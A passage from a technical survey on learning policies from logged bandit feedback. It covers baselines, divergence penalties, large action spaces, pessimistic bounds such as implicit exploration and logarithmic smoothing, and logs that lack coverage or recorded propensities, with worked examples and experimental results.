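No constant baseline works for both halves, because the first needs one between 1 and 2 and the second needs one between 3 and 4. The usual checks don't help either. With a baseline of 2.5, the mean weight is 1, but the policy is no better than the logging policy. BanditNet's selection rule selects 3.5, where the estimated reward is 4 but the true reward is 2.75.

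For two actions, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a lower bound on the regret that this causes on the logged contexts:

expected regret ≥ τ · E[ p_u(x) · Δ(x) ]

Here τ is the smallest propensity, p_u(x) is the probability that the objective is unstable in context x, and Δ(x) is the difference between the two expected rewards. With the original rewards of 1 and 2 and no baseline, the bound is 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5, which equals the regret in the example. Uniform logging keeps importance weights small but makes this problem worse. If the logging policy had shown B 90% of the time, copying it would have led to a regret of only 0.1. When the logging policy is nearly optimal and rewards are very noisy, copying it can help, making bandit error negative.

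A network that chooses poorly on logged contexts may still choose well on new ones, so the bound doesn't rule out good generalization. Brandfonbrener and colleagues ruled it out only for a simple method that treats each new context like the nearest one in the log. In a problem like the first example, that method's regret stays at half the difference in rewards however long the log becomes. They conjecture something similar for neural networks, and their experiments support it. They took 100 contexts with two actions each, redrew the logged actions 20 times, and trained a network on each version. Policy search produced very different policies from one version to the next, while regression produced nearly the same policy each time. Over 50 fresh datasets, policy search had a large bandit error and regression had almost none.

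A doubly robust estimate doesn't solve the problem. If its reward model fits every logged reward exactly, there are no errors left to correct, and the method reduces to regression. Fitting the reward model on separate data avoids this, but the objective can then become unstable again when rewards are noisy.

### Why classification tests hide the problem

In a log made from a classification dataset, the right label has a reward of 1 and every other label has a reward of 0. Subtracting any single baseline between 0 and 1 therefore leaves exactly one action with a positive reward in every context. Most experiments on learning from logs, including the CIFAR-10 test, have used such data.

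Brandfonbrener and colleagues repeated that test with a somewhat larger ResNet and two versions of policy search. The first subtracted a baseline of 0.1 from the rewards, equivalent to b = 0.9 in BanditNet. The second used a baseline of -0.1, or b = 1.1, so right labels earned 1.1 and wrong ones 0.1. This small change makes the objective unstable, and the second version had the largest bandit error. Regression had the smallest, both with uniform logging and with the original logging policy. The stable version of policy search did about as well as regression when the data came from the original logging policy, but did worse with uniform logging. They trained each network only once, so small differences mean little.

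This also explains why BanditNet's good range stopped at 1.0, because above that value wrong labels also have positive rewards. It doesn't explain the poorer results below 0.8, where the objective is still stable.

Thumbs-up ratings have no such protection. Suppose 60% of users like answer A and 80% like answer B, and a network fits every individual rating with a baseline of 0.5. It copies logged answers that got a thumbs-up and avoids those that got a thumbs-down. If the logging policy chose between A and B uniformly at random, the network picks B for 60% of the logged questions. So 72% of users would like its answers, compared with 70% for the logging policy and 80% for always picking B.

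Brandfonbrener and colleagues limit their conclusion to large networks and logs that cover every action. They warn that policy search may do better than regression when the models are small and misspecified, when the logging policy never takes some actions, when an unrecorded factor affects both the action and the reward, or when actions are continuous.

### Removing the effect of the context

A baseline b(x) that depends on the context fixes the problem in the two-part example, with a value of 1.5 for the first half of the questions and 3.5 for the second. To guarantee stability, b(x) must lie between the best action's reward and the rewards of all other actions. Brandfonbrener and colleagues consider finding such a baseline as hard, in general, as learning the rewards themselves. An approximate correction can still be useful. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) describes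 context-dependent baselines for rankings as a way to reduce variance.

Gilotte, Aouali and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification*, removed the effect of the context without estimating b(x). They work at Criteo, where the chance of a click on an ad varies about a hundredfold between contexts but usually less than twofold between a good and an average recommendation. A reward model can therefore learn mostly to predict differences between contexts, which don't matter for the choice of action.

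Their method keeps only the log entries that led to a click. For each one, it draws a second action from the logging policy in the same context. It then trains a classifier to recognize which of the two actions got the click. If m is an action's click rate divided by the average click rate in that context, the ideal classifier outputs m/(1 + m). An ad with a 6% click rate where the average is 4% gets 0.6, and so does an ad with a 0.06% click rate where the average is 0.04%.

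They compared this method with a reward model and a smoothed version of IPS in 100 simulated environments. The figures are average normalized rewards:

| Log entries | Reward model | Click recognition | Smoothed IPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 100,000 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 500,000 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Direct policy search outperformed the reward model at every log size, and the reward model hardly improved after 100,000 entries. This is the opposite of the result with large networks, possibly because these environments have strong context effects, which can confound a reward model.

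In a live test on banner designs, click recognition raised clicks by 0.4% to 0.5% over Criteo's reward model, less than the 1.5% estimated with IPS. Both methods used logistic regression, not deep networks. The team also trained a policy directly on the IPS estimate, which looked clearly better than the reward model on held-out data but did not match that result in the live test. They suspect that earlier ads slightly affected later clicks, but are not sure why this would have hurt IPS more than the other methods.

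### Penalties that suit minibatches

POEM's variance penalty requires an extra pass over the log after every round of updates. An alternative is to penalize a *divergence*, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities are from the logging policy's. Some divergences are plain averages over log entries.

The mean squared weight is one example. When losses lie between -1 and 0, the variance of the weighted losses can't exceed the expected value of w². The average of wᵢ² across the logged entries estimates this value, with a separate term for each entry. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* uses a bound of this type for rankings. Its divergence compares how much exposure the two policies give each item, and it works with stochastic gradient descent. Such a penalty ignores the losses, so it penalizes a rare action that always succeeds as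 much as an equally rare one that always fails.

Another common choice is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which depends on the direction in which we measure it. One direction averages log(π/π0) over actions from the new policy, which the logged data doesn't contain. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) therefore uses the other direction, which averages log(π0/π) over actions from the logging policy, the ones we have in the data. Since π0 is fixed, this penalty amounts to adding -log π(yᵢ|xᵢ) for each entry, the usual objective for imitating examples.

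In the log of ten ratings, with a penalty weight of 1, the learned policy shows B 55% of the time instead of always. A weight of 5 reduces this to about 34%. As the weight grows further, the share approaches 30% rather than the logging policy's true 20%, because the penalty pushes the policy to match how often each answer appears in the log.

A lower baseline can have the same effect. Some methods for language models drop the importance weights and maximize the sum of (rᵢ - b) · log π(yᵢ|xᵢ), with the average reward as b. Meta's AsymRE method sets b somewhat lower. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that AsymRE's objective is the ordinary one plus a term for imitating the logged answers. Lowering b by 0.1 adds 0.1 · log π(yᵢ|xᵢ) for each entry, which is the KL penalty above with a weight of 0.1.

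Clipping the importance weights also changes what the baseline does. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), the baseline then affects actions that the new policy takes much more often than the logging policy did. It holds down their probabilities if it has the right sign, like a milder KL penalty, but makes the policy more deterministic if it has the opposite sign.

### Very many actions

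CIFAR-10 has ten actions, but a catalogue can have a million. Aouali and Sakhi (2025), in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, argue that with so many actions, optimization is a bigger problem than estimation. When a softmax policy is trained with the IPS objective, the effect of a log entry on its action's score is proportional to π · (1 - π), where π is the policy's probability of choosing that action. If training starts with equal probabilities for a million actions, π is 0.000001 and the entry has almost no effect. The effect grows quickly once π starts to rise, so the objective has wide flat areas with steep slopes between them. Aouali and Sakhi show that training can stay stuck for a number of steps proportional to the number of actions, and that the number of poor local optima can grow exponentially.

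They recommend maximizing a weighted log-likelihood instead:

(1/n) Σ (rᵢ / max(pᵢ, c)) · log π(yᵢ|xᵢ)

Here c is a lower limit on the propensities. The logarithm removes the factor π from the gradient, so rare actions get a strong signal from the start. For a softmax policy with linear scores, every local maximum is also a global one. This guarantee covers the common case of training only the last layer of a deep network, but not training the whole network. The ideal solution assigns probabilities in proportion to the clipped rewards, and its most probable action is the one that clipped IPS would choose.

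Aouali and Sakhi tested both approaches on recommendation data with 60,000 films, 200,000 Twitch channels and a million books. The log-likelihood objectives produced better policies on all three datasets and worked with every batch size and learning-rate schedule tested, whereas small changes to these settings could ruin policies trained with IPS-based objectives. Limiting the policy to actions that the logging policy could take made IPS training much more stable. Estimation error didn't predict which objectives would train the better policies, since the log-likelihood objectives were by far the worst at estimating a policy's value. That also means they can't be used to decide whether to deploy a policy.

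This objective doesn't remove the instability that Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe. Its weights are all positive when the rewards are positive, so a network that fits every log entry separately still repeats the logged actions. The network finds the better answer only if it averages over similar contexts.

### A penalty and a baseline together

For a language model, an action is a whole answer, and its importance weight is the product of one ratio per *token*, or piece of text. If the new model gives each token of a 200-token answer 1.05 times the probability the old one did, the weight is about 17,000.

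In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) studied when training on old answers can still work. For a broad class of updates, they proved that training stays at the best policy once it gets there only if the update uses either weights for whole answers or a KL penalty combined with a particular baseline for each context.

In the earlier questions with rewards of 1 for A and 2 for B, we can add a penalty of log(π/π_ref) for moving away from a reference policy π_ref that shows A and B equally often. The policy with the best penalized reward then shows B 73% of the time. The reward minus the penalty is 1 - log(0.27/0.5) for A and 2 - log(0.73/0.5) for B, both about 1.62. With a baseline of 1.62, both answers have a value of zero, so the policy doesn't change whichever one was logged. For questions with rewards of 3 and 4, the best policy is the same and the baseline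 is 3.62. The penalty thus removes the dependence on the logged action that no constant baseline could remove.

Cao and colleagues also show that this update is equivalent to minimizing a squared error, so the method is close to regression, with the policy itself as the reward model. Their basic guarantee requires the log to cover every policy in the class. Lowering the baseline by a constant, as AsymRE does, makes training more cautious, and the log then needs to cover only the policy we compare the result with.

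The baseline has to come from the data, and Cao and colleagues use the average penalized reward of the logged answers to the same question. This works when a developer generates several answers to each question, but when each question has only one rated answer, the average equals that answer's penalized reward, so the update is always zero.

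## Is a variance penalty the best form of caution?

CRM's variance penalty is one form of *pessimism*, which ranks policies by a cautious bound on their performance instead of by the estimate alone. Since 2015, researchers have found other forms that need weaker assumptions and are easier to compute. The newer bounds are much tighter, but the policies they produce differ far less than the bounds do.

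### Why a cautious bound limits regret

Write v(π) for a policy's true average reward, v̂(π) for its estimate and m(π) for a margin of error. Suppose every estimate is within its margin of the truth, and let π̂ be the policy with the highest lower bound, v̂ - m. Then for any competitor π*:

v(π̂) ≥ v̂(π̂) - m(π̂) ≥ v̂(π*) - m(π*) ≥ v(π*) - 2m(π*)

The first step holds because the lower bound is valid, and the second because π̂ has the highest lower bound. The third holds because the estimate for π* is at most m(π*) too low. The regret against π* is therefore at most twice the margin of π*, however unreliable the estimates for other policies are. Without the penalty, the regret is only guaranteed to be at most m(π*) plus the margin of the chosen policy, which tends to be large.

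The third step is easy to overlook. Zero is a valid lower bound on any policy's reward, but it is useless for ranking policies. Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning* to show that an estimate can be a valid bound in one direction without being informative. The second step does not have to be exact. If the optimizer falls short of the best score by some amount, the regret bound rises by only that amount, as *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes for a related method.

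Gabbianelli and colleagues call it contentious whether pessimism is the best strategy. They cite a 2021 result by Xiao and colleagues for the simplest case, a choice among a few actions with no context. In that case, greedy, optimistic and pessimistic methods all achieve the best possible worst-case regret, up to constants. But the worst case includes problems where the best action is rare in the log. Pessimism has an advantage when the log covers the best policy well, because a pessimistic method's regret then depends on how hard that one policy is to evaluate.

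### Staying close to the old policy

London and Sandler derived a different penalty from *PAC-Bayesian* theory, which studies randomized predictors. They treat a policy as a probability distribution over deterministic rules, and the system acts by drawing a rule and following it. The analyst fixes one distribution, the *prior*, before seeing the log, and learns another from the log. In the resulting bound, the KL divergence between the two distributions replaces the number of candidate policies. The logging policy can serve as the prior because it predates the log.

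For softmax policies with normally distributed parameters, the divergence grows with the squared distance between the average parameters θ of the new policy and the parameters θ₀ of the logging policy. This suggests the following objective, where τ is a floor on the propensities and κ is the weight of the penalty:

maximize (1/n) Σ rᵢ · π_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ) / max(pᵢ, τ) - κ · ‖θ - θ₀‖²

The penalty is a simple function of the parameters, so computing it takes no extra pass over the logged data. A second version, like Aouali and Sakhi's objective, replaces π_θ with its logarithm, which removes poor local optima.

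The bound behind this objective explains the shape of the penalty, but it is very loose. With a floor of 0.01, 100,000 log entries and 95% confidence, its main margin is about 1.7 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, even for a policy identical to the prior, so it gives no useful guarantee. London and Sandler also acknowledge that it may be looser than the original CRM bound.

In their experiments the penalty did well anyway. On Fashion-MNIST, the two versions of the objective earned rewards of 0.796 and 0.798, not significantly different from POEM's. On CIFAR-100, where POEM scored below the logging policy's 0.377, they earned 0.555 and 0.614. Raising κ moved the result towards the logging policy, while an ordinary penalty on large parameters moved it towards random choice. However, when the logging policy was worse than random choice, it made a poor prior and the ordinary penalty worked better.

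### Dropping the demand for uniform coverage

The bounds of CRM and of London and Sandler both rely on a cap on the weights or a floor on the propensities. Without a cap or floor, a single action with a propensity near zero ruins the guarantee for the whole class, even if no good policy ever takes that action. The proof in the previous part suggests that neither is necessary, because only the competitor's margin matters.

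Jin, Ren and colleagues showed in 2022 how to avoid it. Their bound, mentioned earlier, depends only on the propensities of the best policy's actions. If p* is the smallest of these, the regret is of order √(log|Π| / (p* · n)), leaving out some logarithmic factors, according to a summary by Gabbianelli and colleagues. The usual empirical Bernstein bound assumes bounded data, so Jin, Ren and colleagues had to prove a version that allows unbounded weights.

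The bound still fails if the logging policy never takes the best policy's action in even one context. The method also gives an infinite penalty to every policy with such a gap, so it excludes a policy that lacks coverage in one context out of a million along with one that lacks it everywhere. And the penalty is incompatible with the cost-sensitive classification software that can search large policy classes.

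Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins fixed the last problem in 2023 with a penalty that sums π(y|x)/π0(y|x) over all actions, not just the logged ones, and averages the result over the logged contexts. But their guarantee again requires a floor on all propensities. Oddly, a heavy penalty also leads to the most frequently logged answer rather than back to the logging policy. In the ten-rating example, the penalty is 1.25 for "always A", 2 for the logging policy and 5 for "always B".

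### Adding a constant to the propensity

Gabbianelli and colleagues removed both the floor and the separate penalty. They use *implicit exploration*, an estimator from earlier work on online learning that adds a small constant γ to every propensity:

v̂_γ(π) = (1/n) Σ rᵢ · π(yᵢ|xᵢ) / (pᵢ + γ)

On average, this multiplies the reward of each action by p/(p + γ). With γ = 0.1, an action with propensity 0.8 loses a ninth of its expected reward, and one with propensity 0.2 loses a third. The bias therefore penalizes rarely logged actions, and the method simply picks the policy with the highest estimate.

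For a finite class Π, the regret against any competitor π* in the class is, with probability at least 1 - α, at most

ln(2|Π|/α) / (γn) + 2γ · C_γ(π*)

where C_γ(π*) is the average over contexts of Σ π*(y|x) · r(x,y) / (π0(y|x) + γ), and r(x,y) is the expected reward. It is small when the logging policy often took the competitor's actions, or when those actions earn little. It can never exceed 1/γ, so the bound stays finite even for propensities of zero.

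The proof treats overestimates and underestimates separately. Suppose everyone likes B, so "always B" has a true reward of 1. The IPS estimate from ten ratings can never fall below 0, but it reaches 5 if all ten happen to show B. When rewards are never negative, the estimate can be far too high but only moderately too low. Earlier proofs used the same margin in both directions, so it had to be wide enough to cover the overestimates.

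Adding γ limits overestimation. With probability at least 1 - α, no policy's estimate exceeds its true reward by more than ln(|Π|/α)/(2γn). This margin is the same for every policy, so subtracting it wouldn't change the ranking, and no explicit penalty is needed. The bound on underestimation has an extra term, 2γ · C_γ(π), but the regret proof uses that bound only for the competitor.

For a thousand candidates, 100,000 log entries and 95% confidence, the recommended γ is about 0.01. If the best policy takes actions that have propensity 0.2 and always succeed, the regret is at most 0.11, whatever the other candidates do. If its actions have propensity 0.01, the bound is 1.02, which is useless. Someone who knew that propensity in advance could set γ to 0.0007 and lower the bound to 0.28. Gabbianelli and colleagues describe a more complicated algorithm that doesn't need this knowledge, but it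 apparently can't run as a single classification problem.

### Logarithmic smoothing

In *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024) proved a family of bounds for every estimator that shrinks weighted rewards towards 0 without changing their sign. They then asked which estimator makes the bound tightest, whereas most researchers choose an estimator first and then look for a bound.

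The answer depends on how many *moments* the bound uses, meaning averages of the weighted rewards, their squares, their cubes and so on. With only the first two, the best choice is to cap each weighted reward at 1/s, where s is a constant. For thumbs-up ratings this is ordinary clipping with M = 1/s. With all the moments, the best choice is not to shrink the weighted rewards at all, because the bound itself then contains a logarithm that does the shrinking:

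v̂_s(π) = (1/n) Σ (1/s) · ln(1 + s · wᵢrᵢ)

When wᵢrᵢ is small, the logarithm is close to wᵢrᵢ - s(wᵢrᵢ)²/2, so the estimate penalizes squared weighted rewards, similar to CRM's variance penalty. When wᵢrᵢ is large, the logarithm keeps growing slowly, whereas clipping stops the growth completely.

The lower bound follows from a short calculation. The exponential of s · n · v̂_s(π) is the product of the terms 1 + s · wᵢrᵢ. With full coverage, each term has expected value 1 + s · v(π), so the product has expected value (1 + s · v(π))ⁿ, which is at most exp(s · n · v(π)). By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds its expected value by a factor of 1/α with probability at most α. Taking logarithms, we get, with probability at least 1 - α:

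v(π) ≥ v̂_s(π) - ln(1/α) / (sn)

Missing coverage only lowers the estimate, so the bound still holds. For a finite policy class Π, ln(|Π|/α) replaces ln(1/α). The margin is again the same for every policy, so the method picks the one with the highest estimate.

Implicit exploration with γ = s/2 has the same margin as logarithmic smoothing, but its terms are never larger than the corresponding logarithms, so its lower bound is never higher. Sakhi and colleagues proved that logarithmic smoothing gives the tighter bound for every policy and every value of s, and that its advantage is largest for short logs and randomized policies.

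### The ten ratings again

*Exponential smoothing*, another alternative, raises the propensity to a power between 0 and 1 before dividing by it. The table scores the ten ratings, where A got four thumbs-up out of seven and B got three out of three:

| Estimate | Always A | Logging policy | Always B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Exponential smoothing, power 0.5 | 0.447 | 0.492 | 0.671 |
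| Implicit exploration, γ = 0.1 | 0.444 | 0.556 | 1.0 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, s = 0.5 | 0.388 | 0.568 | 0.752 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, s = 2 | 0.251 | 0.385 | 0.360 |

With logarithmic smoothing, the choice between "always B" and the logging policy flips when s is about 1.5. Implicit exploration never returns the logging policy, because its estimate is linear in the policy's probabilities, so some policy that always gives the same answer scores highest. That policy is "always B" until γ reaches 1.6 and "always A" after that, because a very large γ makes the ranking depend only on how many thumbs-up each answer received.

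If the search includes all mixtures of A and B, the policy chosen with logarithmic smoothing shows B 89% of the time at s = 0.5 and 54% at s = 2. As s grows, this approaches B's share of the thumbs-up, three sevenths (43%). So heavy smoothing makes the policy show answers in proportion to their thumbs-up, whereas a heavy distance penalty makes it imitate the old system.

The theory's recommended constants are lighter than this. For three candidates and 95% confidence, s is about 0.98, and "always B" wins with a guaranteed reward of only 0.13. From the same ten ratings, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees 0.25 for the logging policy, whose weights are all 1. The smoothed bound has the same width for every policy, so it doesn't reflect how much better we know the logging policy's reward. An operator should therefore check that reward separately before replacing the logging policy. The variance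 penalty does reflect this difference, which is why the logging policy won when the penalty had the weight implied by the empirical Bernstein bound.

### How the methods compare in tests

Sakhi and colleagues measured how far each bound fell short of a good policy's true reward, using logs made from the classification dataset kropt. The logging policy was faulty, and 20% of the feedback was noise. The table gives the shortfall as a percentage of the true reward:

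| Bound | 256 entries | 2,048 entries | 16,384 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalized, by Kuzborskij and colleagues | 100% | 65% | 26% |
| Empirical Bernstein with clipping, as in CRM | 92% | 44% | 14% |
| Implicit exploration | 37% | 17% | 4.1% |
| Clipping with the new two-moment bound | 36% | 20% | 4.9% |
| Logarithmic smoothing | 36% | 16% | 3.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from better proofs rather than better estimators. The two rows for clipping differ only in the bound, and the new bound reduces the shortfall from 92% to 36% on the shortest log. Logarithmic smoothing again gave the tightest bound across about 500 further combinations of datasets, policies and noise levels.

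In a second test, each method chose among four policies: the faulty logging policy, an ideal one, and two trained on the log. Over 110 trials on 11 datasets, plain IPS and the self-normalized estimate sometimes chose a policy worse than the logging policy, but the pessimistic methods never did. Logarithmic smoothing found the best policy about as often as the self-normalized estimate, and more often than the other pessimistic methods.

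The gap narrowed when the task was to learn a policy. Sakhi and colleagues trained policies in 200 settings on four datasets by directly optimizing PAC-Bayesian versions of the bounds. Logarithmic smoothing guaranteed 26% of the largest possible improvement over the logging policy, substantially more than its rivals. The policies it learned achieved 37%, about the same as those learned with implicit exploration.

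Gabbianelli and colleagues also found that implicit exploration and clipping performed about equally well. They made logs from Letter, a dataset of a million examples of the 26 letters, using 20 logging policies, and tried a wide range of values for each method's constant. Implicit exploration and clipping both worked well for most values. The penalty of Wang and colleagues was very sensitive to its constant because some propensities were as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so even a tiny penalty weight produced enormous adjustments.

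Comparisons like these usually change both the way of shrinking the weights and the rule for learning from them. To separate the two, Aouali and colleagues proved one bound that covers every common way of shrinking weights, derived two learning rules from it, and applied each rule to clipping, implicit exploration, exponential smoothing and harmonic weighting. They tested these combinations on MNIST's handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST's clothing images, with logging policies that ranged from worse than random to fairly good.

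The first three performed about equally well, and harmonic weighting did somewhat worse. The same researchers reported large gains from exponential smoothing in 2023, but they now attribute those gains mostly to the learning rule used with it. When they held clipping fixed and varied the learning rule, optimizing their bound gave better policies than optimizing three earlier bounds, except when the logging policy was close to random.

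Their other rule, which adds separate penalties for distance from the logging policy, variance and bias, performed identically to London and Sandler's distance penalty alone. But all three penalties had a fixed weight of 0.00001 in the main experiments, so we can't tell from these results what a well-tuned variance penalty would add. All the tests also used simple policies on classification data, where one action is clearly right. Ordinary clipping is hard to beat on such problems, and the evidence gives no strong reason to prefer a newer way of shrinking the weights.

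### Caution about outcomes

All these methods guard against error in an estimated average, which more data reduces. An operator may also care about how much the outcomes themselves vary, and that variation remains however much data is collected. A doctor, for example, may prefer a treatment with a slightly lower average benefit if it rarely goes badly wrong.

*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) combines the two. Its method uses importance weights to estimate the whole distribution of rewards under a new policy, calculates a risk measure from it, and subtracts a margin. The measure can be, for example, the average reward minus a multiple of the variance, or *conditional value at risk*, which averages only the outcomes in one tail of the distribution.

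It is also less sensitive to missing coverage than the method of Jin and colleagues. If the logging policy never takes the evaluated policy's action in 2% of the logged contexts, the margin for the estimated distribution grows by 0.02 instead of becoming infinite. A distribution function always lies between 0 and 1, which limits the error that each uncovered context can add.

Wan and colleagues proved that regret shrinks at the same rate for risk-averse goals as for average reward, and they conclude that these goals are statistically no harder to learn. Their conclusion holds for the rate but not for the constant. For conditional value at risk over the extreme 5% of outcomes, the bound is 20 times as wide as for the average, so reaching the same bound takes about 400 times as much data.

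When a reward can only be 0 or 1, as with thumbs-up ratings, its average determines its whole distribution. Any measure that rises with the share of thumbs-up therefore ranks policies in the same order as the average does.

### When caution keeps the old policy in place

If all the margins hold, a pessimistic search is sure to leave the old policy when some candidate's true advantage over it is more than twice the candidate's margin, because the candidate's lower bound is then above the old policy's true reward. The search may miss smaller improvements.

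Suppose 70% of users like the old system's answers and 75% would like a new policy's, and we switch only if the new policy's estimated lead is at least two standard errors of the IPS estimate. If the new policy's answers have propensity 0.2, about 20,000 logged ratings are enough to guarantee the switch. With propensity 0.01, it takes about 480,000. Tighter bounds reduce these numbers, but they can't make up for ratings missing from the log.

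Too large a penalty can favour a policy that has never earned any observed reward, as CRM's variance penalty can, and this can be worse than keeping the old system. Gabbianelli and colleagues point out that implicit exploration avoids this problem. It gives a policy with no observed reward an estimate of zero, so any policy with a positive estimate ranks above it.

Some of the caution is also unnecessary. The bounds assess each policy on its own, but the operator wants to know whether the new policy is better than the old one. In *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*, Haddouche and Sakhi (2026) note that the guarantee for logarithmic smoothing stays loose even if the logging policy is already the best one. They adjust the estimator to bound a policy's improvement over the average of the policies deployed so far. The uncertainty in that comparison vanishes as the deployed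 policies approach the best one.

They also studied what happens when the operator deploys each new policy, collects more ratings and retrains on all the data. The table shows the final reward for the same total number of interactions, starting from a policy that chooses at random. Because of noise in the feedback, the highest possible reward is 0.8.

| Deployments | MNIST, original | MNIST, adjusted | CIFAR-100, original | CIFAR-100, adjusted |
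|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.674 | 0.678 | 0.197 | 0.207 |
| 5 | 0.758 | 0.766 | 0.344 | 0.380 |
| 10 | 0.782 | 0.791 | 0.406 | 0.455 |
| 100 | 0.781 | 0.789 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

On CIFAR-100, collecting better data helped far more than a better form of caution. Splitting the same budget over ten deployments doubled the reward, while adjusting the estimator added between 5% and 12%. With 100 possible actions, a random policy rarely tries the right one, and each new policy tries it more often.

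Haddouche and Sakhi also compared their methods with a sequential version of CRM that Zenati and colleagues published in 2023. The sequential version was too conservative in the early rounds, when it had few interactions to learn from, and ended with worse results than the adjusted method on all four datasets. Part of the difference may be because it starts with very small batches and trains only on the latest one.

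The faster learning rate proved for the adjusted method requires that the best action be clearly better than the others in a good share of contexts, and that every deployed policy keep giving it at least some fixed probability. The second condition fails if a cautious learner settles on a policy that almost never tries the alternatives. Each new log then contains little data on them, so their margins of error stay wide and the learner keeps choosing the old policy until someone deliberately shows the alternatives more often.

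## What if the logs lack randomness, coverage or recorded probabilities?

The methods so far work best when the old system chose actions at random, gave every useful action some chance of being chosen, and recorded the probabilities. Many real systems do none of this. Better estimation can partly compensate, but no method can learn the value of an action from a log that holds no information about it.

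### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose a system always answered a question with A, which half of users like, and never showed C. The logs would have the same distribution whether every user would like C or none would, so a learning method can't use them to tell the two cases apart. If the method returns a policy that shows C with probability q and A otherwise, that policy falls short of the best one by 0.5 · (1 - q) if every user likes C and by 0.5 · q if none do. One of these shortfalls is always at least 0.25, however large the log is.

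Swaminathan and Joachims take this kind of argument from a 2008 paper on policy evaluation by Langford, Strehl and Wortman. How a method treats an action missing from the logs depends entirely on its assumptions. IPS, for example, scores such an action as 0, which is the worst possible when losses run from -1 to 0.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) proved in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that, even with unlimited data, the policy chosen by IPS can fall short by the full range of rewards times the largest probability that any candidate policy gives to untried actions. In their example, rewards run from -1 to 0, so IPS scores untried actions as 0, the best possible reward. A policy that takes untried actions 60% of the time can then have a true reward of -0.7 but look as good as one with -0.1, because the estimate leaves out up to 0.6 of its losses.

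### Turning down the randomness

Swaminathan and Joachims tested how much randomness POEM needs by multiplying the logging policy's parameters by α, which ranged from 0.5 to 32. If one action is twice as probable as another at α = 1, it is 65,536 times as probable at α = 16.

On the LYRL dataset, POEM beat both the logging policy and the rule of always taking that policy's most probable action, as long as the logging policy retained some randomness. From α = 16 upwards, POEM only matched that rule, and at α = 32 the logging policy was deterministic to within the computer's precision. The other datasets showed the same pattern.

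Swaminathan and Joachims see this as evidence of robust learning, but copying the log would give the same result. When every propensity is close to 1 and no loss is above 0, a policy that repeats the logged actions has almost the lowest possible IPS estimate. POEM did no harm at this point, but it was no longer learning from the feedback.

### A system that always gives the same answer

The derivation of IPS divides by π0(y|x), which is 0 for every action but one if the logging system is deterministic. The logged action has propensity 1, so IPS multiplies each reward by the probability that the new policy repeats the old choice. If rewards are never negative, no policy can score higher than one that always repeats the old choices.

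Learning from such a log relies on similar contexts in which the system happened to act differently, as researchers have tried with machine translation. Deliberate exploration is more reliable. If a system shows its top-ranked answer 95% of the time and otherwise picks uniformly among ten answers, every answer has a propensity of at least 0.005, so no weight exceeds 200.

*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* analyzes how best to explore. Without any prior knowledge, uniform exploration has the smallest worst-case error. If we know both the new policy and the rewards, the best logging policy shows each action in proportion to π(y|x) times the square root of the action's chance of a thumbs-up. Suppose the new policy shows two answers equally often, one liked by 25% of users and the other by all of them. The best logging policy then shows the popular answer two thirds of the time.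 The variance per log entry is 0.17, compared with 0.23 if we ran the new policy itself, and 75% of users like what they see instead of 62.5%.

Rough reward estimates help choose which actions to explore when collecting logs. In a simulation with 10,000 actions, 1,000 log entries from a policy that chose among the ten actions with the highest estimated rewards gave as accurate an evaluation as 100,000 entries from a uniform policy. The policy under evaluation also chose among the ten best actions, so the comparison favours narrow exploration. The narrower log has no data on the other 9,990 actions, and one of them may be better than the estimates suggest.

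### Actions the old system never tried

Some systems choose at random but exclude some options, as language models do when they never sample unlikely words. Sachdeva and colleagues compared remedies on CIFAR-10 and a credit card fraud dataset, using logging policies in which they set every propensity below 0.01 to zero.

Forbidding untried actions makes IPS unbiased again, but this approach did poorly, probably because it often rules out the best action. It is also slow because the system has to recalculate the old policy's probabilities in every new context. After several rounds of retraining, the system needs all the earlier policies too.

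Another option is to fill in the missing rewards with a reward model. Doubly robust estimates already do this, because their formula keeps the model's prediction for an untried action and no logged outcome corrects it. These estimates worked well with a good reward model, but accuracy fell substantially when Sachdeva and colleagues removed input features from the model.

They recommend restricting the policy class to policies that give untried actions a total probability of at most κ. We can estimate this probability from the mean weight, because

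expected value of S(π) + probability of untried actions = 1

On a large log, a policy with S = 0.9 gives about 10% of its probability to untried actions. Enforcing the limit with a Lagrange multiplier again amounts to subtracting a constant from the losses, as in BanditNet. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only from 88.4% to 84.7% as the share of untried actions rose from 43% to 81%. But each photograph has only one correct label, which is the easiest case for a constant baseline.

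We can't use any of this to estimate how good a brand-new action is. The method in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* uses logs from other sources, such as hospitals that already give a treatment that is new to the target hospital. It pools the logs of similar hospitals with importance weights and uses a reward model for the differences between them. The estimate is unbiased if the pooled logs cover the treatment and the reward model's error is the same in every hospital. Nobody can check the second condition, because the target hospital has never given the treatment.

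### Propensities estimated afterwards

If a system did not record its propensities, we can fit a model that predicts its choices from the context. Small propensities then cause most of the trouble, because the weight contains 1/p. In this table, each fitted propensity is 0.01 too low, 60% of users like the action, and the new policy always takes it:

| True propensity | Fitted propensity | Correct weight | Weight used | Average IPS reward |
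|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.25 | 1.27 | 0.61 |
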